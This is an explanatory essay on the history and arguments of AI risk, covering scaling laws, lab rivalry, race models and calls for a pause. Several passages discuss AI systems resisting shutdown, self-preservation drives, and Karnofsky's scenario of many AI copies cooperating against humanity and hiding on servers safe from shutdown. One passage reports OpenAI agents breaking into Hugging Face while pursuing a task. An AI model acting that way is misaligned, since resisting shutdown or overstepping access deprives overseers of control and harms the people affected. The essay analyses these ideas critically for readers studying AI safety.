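In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave an example of what numbers can do. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search for unusual molecular machinery in DNA databases. The company's rounded figures, which The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reported, were about 950 agents and 21 hours. That makes

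950 × 21 = 19,950 agent-hours,

or about ten working years of 2,000 hours each.

But an agent-hour here is very different from a human hour. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, gives more exact numbers: 949 agent sessions, 21.5 hours and 215.6 million tokens. The agents opened new tasks as they went, so many of them cannot have run for the whole period, and 19,950 agent-hours is probably an upper bound. The token count implies a much lower figure. At the speeds Artificial Analysis measured for two recent Google models, 57 and 110 tokens per second, a single copy could write 215.6 million tokens in about 540 to 1,050 hours. That is three to six months of working time, if the model Anthropic used runs at a similar speed. An agent writes far more text in an hour than a person would, but some of that text is repetition or checking that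 an experienced biologist would not need. Anthropic's own comparison was also modest, saying that such analyses might normally take weeks or months.

The agents looked for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 candidate partner families and filed 19 reports for people to read. One agent, reading raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, noticed a long run of repeats resembling those in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why having many agents helped. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses other oddities. Experts notice such oddities, but there are too few of them to read billions of sequences.

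Credit for the finding is disputed. In *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), The Irish Times reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its work with Claude and called the result "essentially the same finding". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking it, and thinks it more plausible that people guided the search more than the company implied. Nobody disputes that the agents got through a great deal of data in a day, but how independently they worked is contested.

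The search was also close to ideal for using many agents, because they could examine different stretches of DNA without waiting for each other. The later laboratory work, all done by human scientists, was different because even a mind that thinks 33 times as fast has to wait for a virus to infect a bacterium. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does.

A commenter in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion had raised a broader doubt in 2014. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, because the scientific community cannot absorb most of what its members produce. Another participant, who had worked on graphene, attributed the decline to harder problems, since the easy experiments were gone and each new one was much harder than the last. AI copies that share memories could largely remove a bottleneck in absorbing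 results, but if the remaining problems are simply harder, extra copies help less and cleverer ones are needed.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Many people find it hard to believe in a machine far cleverer than any person. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the danger doesn't depend on one. His essay on Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, runs roughly as follows:

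1. Somebody builds an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task that a person can do remotely from a computer.
2. Training the system takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it.
3. The developer can therefore use the training hardware to run a huge number of copies.
4. The copies earn money, which buys more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have.
5. If the copies worked together against people, they could win through numbers and resources, even if none was individually superior to a talented human.

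Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same figure Moravec had reached for the brain. With as much computation as training took, the developer could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The same amount could run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.

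That result depends heavily on the size of the training run. Dividing GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ training operations in the same way gives only about 6,300 copies running for a year. Karnofsky's imagined run is 50,000 times as large. If human-level AI turns out to need much less training than he assumed, it will arrive sooner but with a smaller initial population. The smaller start would leave some extra time, though perhaps not much, because 6,300 copies growing 25-fold each year would become 300 million in a little over three years.

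Karnofsky answered several objections. He argued that AIs without bodies could still earn money, recruit human allies and operate machinery remotely. He agreed that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he expected a large population of AIs to find servers that were safe from shutdown. (Later writers worked out such takeover scenarios in detail.) Many companies and governments would have AI and might balance each other, but he argued that this wouldn't help if the AIs sided with each other instead of with their owners.

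The argument depends mostly on that last condition, which Karnofsky deliberately assumed, asking readers to suppose that the systems cooperate against humanity "for some weird reason". Bostrom had suggested that copies might share goals because they are duplicates. This makes cooperation easier to imagine among copies of one model than among models that rival companies trained separately. Copies also share weaknesses, so a monitor that catches one of them may catch them all. Karnofsky gives good reason to think that hundreds of millions of hostile human-level AIs could defeat humanity, but he leaves open whether anyone will build hostile ones.

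### Ability does not fix goals

Good had relied on the first ultraintelligent machine being docile. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom denied that wisdom comes with intelligence, which would have been one reason to expect the machine to be docile, or at least kind. The orthogonality thesis, which he named in that paper, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. His example, from 2003, was a superintelligence whose only aim is to make paperclips.

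A chess program's ability is separate from its goal. It searches ahead through possible moves and picks the one that leads to the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the goal changes but the search does not, so the program will look just as skillfully for the quickest way to lose. People can also know that something is wrong and do it anyway, and it is hard to see why a machine could not. This weakens the possible objection that a general mind, unlike a chess program, would discover moral truths and act on them.

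The thesis means only that a clever system with terrible goals is possible in principle. That removes a reason for comfort, but alarm would require evidence that such a system is likely, and for that we need to know which goals developers' methods produce.

The way the field developed has weakened one of the older worries. Bostrom considered a machine that is told to make people smile and paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. At the time, it seemed that programmers might have to spell out human values in code. Language models instead learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and they are quite good at recognising that nobody wants a paralysed face. People who expect alignment by default argue that such models absorb human values along with human language.

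They may be right in part, but a model can represent a value without being governed by it. A novelist who understands kindness can also write a convincing murderer, and models learn from writing that depicts both kindness and cruelty. Developers then reward models for finishing tasks and passing tests, which can pull their behaviour in other directions. Human values would not make a system safe to control either. People generally dislike taking orders and do not want to be killed, so a machine that had absorbed those attitudes might resist being switched off more than one designed only to make paperclips.

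### Reasons to stay switched on

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine could be dangerous even if its goal had nothing to do with harming people. He claimed that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself and gather resources at other people's expense. It would do this only because staying on and having more computers would let it play more chess. In 2012 Bostrom generalised the point as instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate aims are useful for a very wide range of final goals. His list included preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources.

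A simple calculation shows why these aims turn up so often. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among 99 others. If we pick its favourite outcome at random, it has a reason to stay on 99 times out of 100. Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved theorems of this kind for idealised agents that always make the best available choice. But developers don't pick goals at random. They train for particular behaviour, which could include accepting shutdown.

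Chess programs are also an awkward counterexample to Omohundro's argument. They have been far better than any person for about twenty years, and none has resisted being turned off. They consider only moves on the board, and their model of the world doesn't include an off switch. His argument requires a system that has a goal extending into the future, understands enough to see that shutdown would interfere with that goal, and can act to prevent it. A system that meets all three conditions can be expected to resist shutdown unless something outweighs its reason to do so. General-purpose agents come much closer to meeting them than chess programs do, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for information that would help with their task.

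Developers could try to avoid the problem by building tools without goals. Karnofsky himself made this case in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute. Google Maps, he noted, displays the best route but does nothing to make the driver follow it. He argued that a very advanced AI could work the same way, giving advice and leaving the action to people. He was right that developers can build such systems, and the first widely used chatbots were fairly close to his description. But the market does not produce tools without goals by default, because customers will pay more for finished work than for advice on how to do it. Companies therefore soon added the software that turns a model into an agent.

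Another way to keep a system from resisting shutdown is to make it unsure of its goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked this out with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action first, and the owner knows whether it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot whose only goal is to do what its owner wants therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

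The robot has less reason to defer as its judgment improves relative to the owner's. If the owner judges wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4. Deferring also gains the robot nothing if it is certain what the owner wants. A superintelligence might well be nearly certain, and might regard its owner as wrong most of the time. So uncertainty can make a machine correctable for a while, but it is least dependable in the machines that people would most need to correct.

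Instrumental convergence comes closer than orthogonality to showing that loss of control is likely, but only for systems that already have far-reaching goals that conflict with what people want. Finding out how often training produces such goals requires experiments on actual models.

### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell explained the worry about control without relying on a theory of goals. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human line. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide about logging, hunting and conservation. His gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

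Mountain gorillas show that a species can do well after losing the final say over its future. Their numbers fell to about 250 in the early 1980s and have since risen above 1,000 because enough people wanted to protect them. The gorillas had no control over either change.

The comparison with gorillas is only suggestive as evidence about AI. It shows that a less intelligent species can permanently lose control of its future without anyone planning it. But gorillas did not design humans, choose what humans learned, test them before release or keep the power to switch them off. A less intelligent party can also get its way, as a baby does with its mother, an example Geoffrey Hinton likes to cite. Evolution made mothers care about their babies, and the alignment problem is whether developers can do something similar with machines.

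Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison on different grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the important thing is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which is different from intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their ancestors of 50,000 years ago, who had no such power over gorillas. People gained it by accumulating knowledge, tools and organisation. On this view, AI also makes the people who use it more powerful, and the sensible policy is to limit what AI systems may do rather than how intelligent they are.

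The objection is right about history, and it shows that a higher test score would not by itself lead to world domination. It is less reassuring about the future, because AI systems can also use knowledge, tools and organisation, and many fast copies could be very good at accumulating them. A brilliant system with no money, no network connection and no one who acts on its advice has little power. People can keep it that way, but only at a commercial cost, as Vinge pointed out, because buyers would prefer a less restricted rival.

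## 2010 to 2022: rival laboratories and one method

Vinge had predicted that competition would produce superhuman machines whatever governments wanted, but in 2010 there was hardly any competition. Few researchers admitted to wanting AGI, and few investors would pay for it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London that year to build what Google DeepMind now calls "general AI systems". By the end of 2022 DeepMind had two well-funded rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders thought AGI could be very dangerous. All three companies were training large neural networks in much the same way.

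### DeepMind's plan for a single team

Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer, told Fortune that DeepMind's mission was "solving intelligence—and then using it to solve everything else". Legg was just as ambitious and worried more openly. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview with the web forum LessWrong, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. At the end of that year he put the most likely date for human-level AI at 2025. He gave job applicants similar warnings. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that she took the job even though talking to Legg had made her worry about her children's future.

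According to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Hassabis wanted to address the danger by bringing the best AI developers together on one team. He imagined elite scientists working at a secluded research centre, rather like the Manhattan Project. A team without rivals would have time to stop and check its work. But everyone else would have to trust whoever ran it, and Elon Musk, for one, did not.

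The team also needed compute, and DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 mainly because Google credibly promised to supply enough. Facebook had offered more money. Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, had tried to buy the company and took the rejection badly. In 2015 he and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Both then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt they had used what they heard at the meeting to double-cross him.

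### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he added, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, correspondence that became public mostly through Musk's later lawsuit. A month later Altman proposed that the new laboratory should create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals.

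Altman's argument leaves out the effect of a second well-funded laboratory, which gives the first a reason to hurry. One person may have no influence over whether AI ever arrives, but a rival laboratory can change how soon it arrives and how carefully people build it. Anyone who expects to do better than the current leader can make the same argument, and most founders expect to, though they can't all be the safest.

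On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and asked to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February 2016 Musk was warning that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind", and that DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" was causing him extreme stress. In April he wrote that OpenAI was created because no single company or person should control AI's power.

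The founders had planned to spread the technology as widely as possible, and this promise most distinguished OpenAI from Google. In January 2016, when OpenAI was three weeks old, a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, privately agreed in part. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing would help somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk answered "Yup".

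Some of Musk's co-founders then began to worry that he could control AGI himself. According to a timeline OpenAI (2024) published during its lawsuit with Musk, its leaders realised in 2017 they would need billions of dollars for compute, and Musk demanded majority ownership and control of a new for-profit company. Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, replied that this could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. They reminded him that he had worried about Hassabis creating an AGI dictatorship. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

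Seven former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that some safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, so people who want to study those problems need access to such models and may have to build them. This is a better argument than Altman's, because it could hold even if every rival were careful. But it commits a safety laboratory to keeping up with the others, which takes so much compute that the laboratory needs customers to pay for it.

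Anthropic had a version of Claude in the spring of 2022, but at first used it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Mallaby writes that OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product, and that after the public took to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Anthropic's restraint had very little effect, partly because OpenAI didn't know about it.

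### A model of the race

Two years before OpenAI existed, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had worked out a small mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is

score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety. The losers' precautions make no difference.

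Suppose one team has capability 0.5 and safety 0.6, and a weaker team has capability 0.3 and safety 0.3. Their scores are

0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.

The weaker team wins because it is less careful, and the chance of disaster is 0.7. If the stronger team had won with its original precautions, the chance would have been 0.4.

The stronger team could then cut its safety to just under 0.5 to regain the lead, and the weaker team could cut again. Where this stops depends on how much each team minds losing. In the model, a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures hostility. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

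If the teams know each other's capabilities, they stop cutting safety when the stronger team's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The lead here is 0.2, so at full hostility (e = 1) the stronger team wins with safety 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent, higher than either team's original choice would have produced. At e = 0.5 its safety is 0.4 and the chance is 60 per cent. If e is 0.2 or less, the stronger team can take every precaution and still win, because the weaker team would rather lose than take the risk needed to overtake it.

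Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average over many possible races, in which each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A larger μ means that skill counts for more compared with cutting corners. For μ = 1 their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
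| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, more hostility between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does. Extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. This is a difficulty for people who want laboratories to be open about their progress, although when hostility is lower, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only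 their own.

The founding of OpenAI added a team to the race and, judging by Musk's emails, much hostility. But the percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes one winner and one decisive moment, while real laboratories release a series of systems and can learn from small failures. It doesn't account for false beliefs, such as the rumour about Anthropic. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but sometimes they help. Training on human ratings, for example, came largely out of alignment research, and Pachocki calls it key to the early AI assistants.

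### The bitter lesson

The laboratories settled on the same method. This mattered because if each had needed its own secret insight, most would probably have failed, and stopping one might have stopped the race. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, explained why researchers kept returning to this method. He argued that over 70 years, general methods that use a lot of computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge.

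In chess, the program that defeated Kasparov relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned from examples replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton explained that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed. Built-in knowledge helps during a single project, but computing soon gets so much cheaper that methods that can use more of it win.

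Sutton picked these cases with hindsight, and even the winning methods contain some human knowledge. Vision networks commonly use convolution, which builds in the fact that a cat is still a cat in another part of the picture. So researchers still have to decide which few assumptions to build in. But if Sutton is even mostly right, no laboratory can expect a private theory of how minds work to keep it ahead for long, and any rival with enough money can buy chips.

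In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI lacked key ideas and that large clusters of computers "play a less important role". By June 2017 he had changed his mind, writing that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. In July he wrote that the simplest early ideas about neural networks "were right all along" and had needed modern hardware. Engineers had meanwhile learned to run one experiment on hundreds of chips at once. He estimated that this had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and meant that university laboratories could no longer keep up with Google.

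His forecasts from that July were too optimistic. He thought AGI could take less than $10 billion of hardware, and companies have since spent many times that. He expected that within three years AI would prove a long-standing theorem, consistently win programming competitions and chat convincingly. AI now does all three, but it took longer. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" by 2020, and it still isn't.

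DeepMind was slower to accept the lesson. According to Mallaby, Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as all brute force and no intelligence. The LessWrong reviewer adds that DeepMind fell behind for a while because it underestimated scaling around 2019.

### Scaling laws

Until 2020, belief in scaling was mostly a matter of experience and taste. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then measured the returns. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and recorded the error score L on text the models had not seen. When neither data nor model size was holding a model back, they found a power law:

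L = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C is the compute used in training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies L by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, and so lowers it by about 11 per cent. Halving L takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

These returns are better than they look because L is a logarithm. At L = 3, a model gives the correct next token a typical probability of e⁻³, or 5 per cent. Lowering L by 11 per cent raises that to 6.9 per cent, and the gain applies to every token in a long text. Developers can use the law to forecast how much better a model will predict text, but not which abilities will come with a lower L, or when a model will be able to write a working program.

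The regularity of the gains mattered more to the race than their size. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, so a company could estimate what a much larger training run would achieve before paying for it. The design of the network made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40, and L changed by only a few per cent. A rival that didn't know OpenAI's exact design could therefore expect similar results from a similar amount of compute. Four of the paper's ten authors, including Kaplan and Dario Amodei, soon left to co-found Anthropic.

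Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so developers must divide a given amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it for a bigger model. With ten times the compute, their formula makes the model 5.4 times as large and the data only 1.9 times. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute but was four times as large and trained on only 300 billion tokens.

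*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that DeepMind's correction to OpenAI's formula helped as much as using 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2, and four times the compute for one the size of Google's much larger PaLM. DeepMind published the correction, so every other laboratory could use it too.

These laws are curves fitted to data, so the trends may not continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as local empirical models and adds a floor, L∞, to the equation (L = L∞ + AC^−α), because no amount of compute makes human writing perfectly predictable. Developers now often train on far more than the 20 tokens per parameter of Chinchilla's 2022 recipe, since a smaller model is cheaper to run. Since 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought, which the 2020 law doesn't cover.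 Sutton himself said in 2025 that language models were a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from their own experience. Reinforcement learning partly addresses that objection.

### Would somebody else have done it?

Laboratories that read each other's papers aren't making discoveries independently, so their agreement alone doesn't show that someone else would have built the same systems. Older evidence comes from *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), in which the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by two or more people, including calculus and the telephone. They argued that once the necessary earlier inventions exist, somebody is likely to make the next one. The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 such cases with Elinor Barber in the early 1960s. He argued that many apparently single discoveries would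 also have been made more than once if other researchers hadn't stopped work when they learned of the first.

Such lists leave out the inventions that nobody made, and two people on a list may have invented rather different things. In about a third of Merton's cases, the discoveries came ten or more years apart, and ten years could be enough to learn how to control AI. Newton and Leibniz needed little more than paper to develop calculus, but a frontier laboratory, one that trains the most capable models of its time, needs buildings full of chips.

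Reasoning models are a closer test. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users partly so that competitors could not train their own models on it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 per cent for OpenAI's o1.

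In DeepSeek's simple method, software had a model write several answers to each problem, checked the final results automatically, and adjusted the model's weights to favour answers that scored above the group's average. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the company reported that this alone raised an ordinary language model's score on the competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. On the same day, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced a model with a similar method and results.

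The two Chinese companies may have worked independently of each other, but both knew that OpenAI had succeeded with reinforcement learning. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's lead was also longer than four months, since Pachocki dates its first convincing results to mid-2023, about a year and a half before R1. OpenAI lost most of that lead soon after it turned the secret work into a product.

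Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a broader measure of how fast others catch up. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated, using an index that combines many benchmarks, that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. At the end of 2026 they were still some months behind. Benchmark comparisons may understate the gap, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests and because the comparisons leave out models that companies have not released.

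Because rivals trail the leading laboratory by only a few months, a laboratory that stops alone will probably delay progress at the frontier very little. But that lag measures how fast rivals can follow a leader whose products they can study. If all the leaders stopped, the followers would have to find the next method themselves, and nobody has measured how long that would take.

### Few companies, few suppliers

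Inside the laboratories, the reasoning hasn't changed much since 2015. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces the next, better systems. His reason is that "it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He adds that he isn't implying that greatly accelerating the field is "the right collective action". These positions are consistent, since a team in the race model can also cut its precautions while wishing that nobody would.

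Critics answer that a race among so few competitors is a choice. Fortune (2026) quotes Hassabis as counting "five or six" other leaders, along with the Chinese laboratories. The laboratories depend on even fewer suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips for training AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. The US government has used this bottleneck to restrict China's access to chips since 2022. DeepSeek still trained R1's underlying model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules, so the restrictions are more likely to slow a rival than to stop it.

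O'Sullivan describes a "manufacture of inevitability", in which executives present AGI as a force of nature and each company justifies its speed by pointing to a less careful competitor. Investors then fund AGI because it seems near, researchers follow the money, and other kinds of AI are underfunded. On this account, the prediction comes true because it attracted the resources. It also brings the people who make it investment and light regulation, and makes them look indispensable.

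The founding emails partly support him. Altman told Musk that AI was unstoppable in the same message that suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk became one of the project's main backers. China, now the usual reason for not slowing down, had little to do with the founding. The email about beating Google doesn't mention China, and in OpenAI's own timeline Musk doesn't forward an article about Chinese ambitions until July 2017. The LessWrong reviewer suspects that China is mostly a rationalisation, and points out that more hostile countries have cooperated on nuclear non-proliferation.

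But a belief can serve the people who hold it and still be true. Altman was writing privately, years before OpenAI had investors to impress, so he probably meant what he wrote. Aguirre does not call AGI inevitable either, so he could accept O'Sullivan's point that "different choices would produce different futures". Aguirre and O'Sullivan disagree about whether companies would slow down if the talk of inevitability stopped. They would probably not slow down much, since they also compete for customers, who will pay for a better model whatever anyone believes about AGI.

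The race model shows why an agreement is attractive and why it is hard to keep. In the earlier example, the two teams have capabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, at half hostility. If they compete, the stronger team has an expected value of 0.4 and the weaker 0.2. If both keep a promise to take every precaution, the stronger team wins safely and the values rise to 1 and 0.5. But the weaker team could instead break the promise, cut its safety to 0.79, win the race and get 0.79 rather than 0.5. An agreement therefore needs a way to detect cheating, and large chip orders are easier to trace than a decision to skip a safety test.

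## 2023 to 2025: calls to stop, and technologies people have held back

The best-known attempt at such an agreement is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every important developer, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories also asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and argued that technology executives shouldn't make that decision.

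The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. According to The Decoder, early signatories included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio, Russell and three DeepMind researchers. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

Even a willing laboratory would have had trouble proving that it had paused. The letter included no method of verification, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, and its limit was unclear. It called for a pause on training models "more powerful" than GPT-4, but the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred to "larger" models. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so its rivals could not know what counted as larger. Power is also hard to use as a limit, because developers find out how capable a model is only by training it.

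### What the laboratories did

No leading laboratory announced a pause. In April 2023, Gizmodo reported Altman's statement that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", but he was describing the company's existing plans. He called the letter "sort of silly" because an earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. In May, Google's *Introducing PaLM 2* described the company's next model, Gemini, as "still in training". Musk launched xAI in July, less than four months after signing the letter. In September, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

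There is little reason to think the letter made anyone hurry, although Gizmodo (2023) called the pause "more like a firing gun". ChatGPT had already shown companies how many customers they could win, and they behaved as one would expect if the letter had no effect.

The letter had more effect on politics. In an interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether to slow down. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with helping to make fears about AI respectable, and notes that the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies in the following months. Hoffman, who by then had his own AI company, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter were "virtue signaling" and had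 undermined their credibility with AI developers.

*Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a better objection. The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so unless somebody can enforce it on the others, its main effect is to make the careful companies lose their lead. The essay also points out that alignment researchers learn more from advanced models, which is a reason to save a pause for later. Neither point is an argument against a pause that governments enforce on everyone, but in 2023 no government was close to doing that.

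### From a pause to a prohibition

In May 2023 the heads of the three laboratories, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did Hinton and Bengio. Its single sentence says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was easier to sign than the pause letter because it didn't commit anyone to stop doing anything. But it made the danger much harder to dismiss as a worry of people who don't understand the technology.

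The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, goes further than either. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which should stay in force until two conditions are both met:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

The statement calls for a ban with no end date, and the ban would cover superintelligence itself rather than models above a certain size. This avoids the problem of measuring GPT-4, but nobody knows beforehand which training run will produce superintelligence, and a company can always describe its next model as a better assistant. A working ban would still need a limit that inspectors could measure.

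The signatories have little else in common. Besides Hinton and Wozniak, Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser. The institute's list of its open letters gives 134,015 signatures. The statement's own site has shown 71,390, presumably an earlier count.

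Most Americans seem to agree with them, but the size of the majority depends on which other answers a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults in which 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

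The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters. They preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21. And 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than people until they can show that it can be controlled. Common Dreams reports another 2026 poll, by Data for Progress, in which 68 per cent supported and 25 per cent opposed a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

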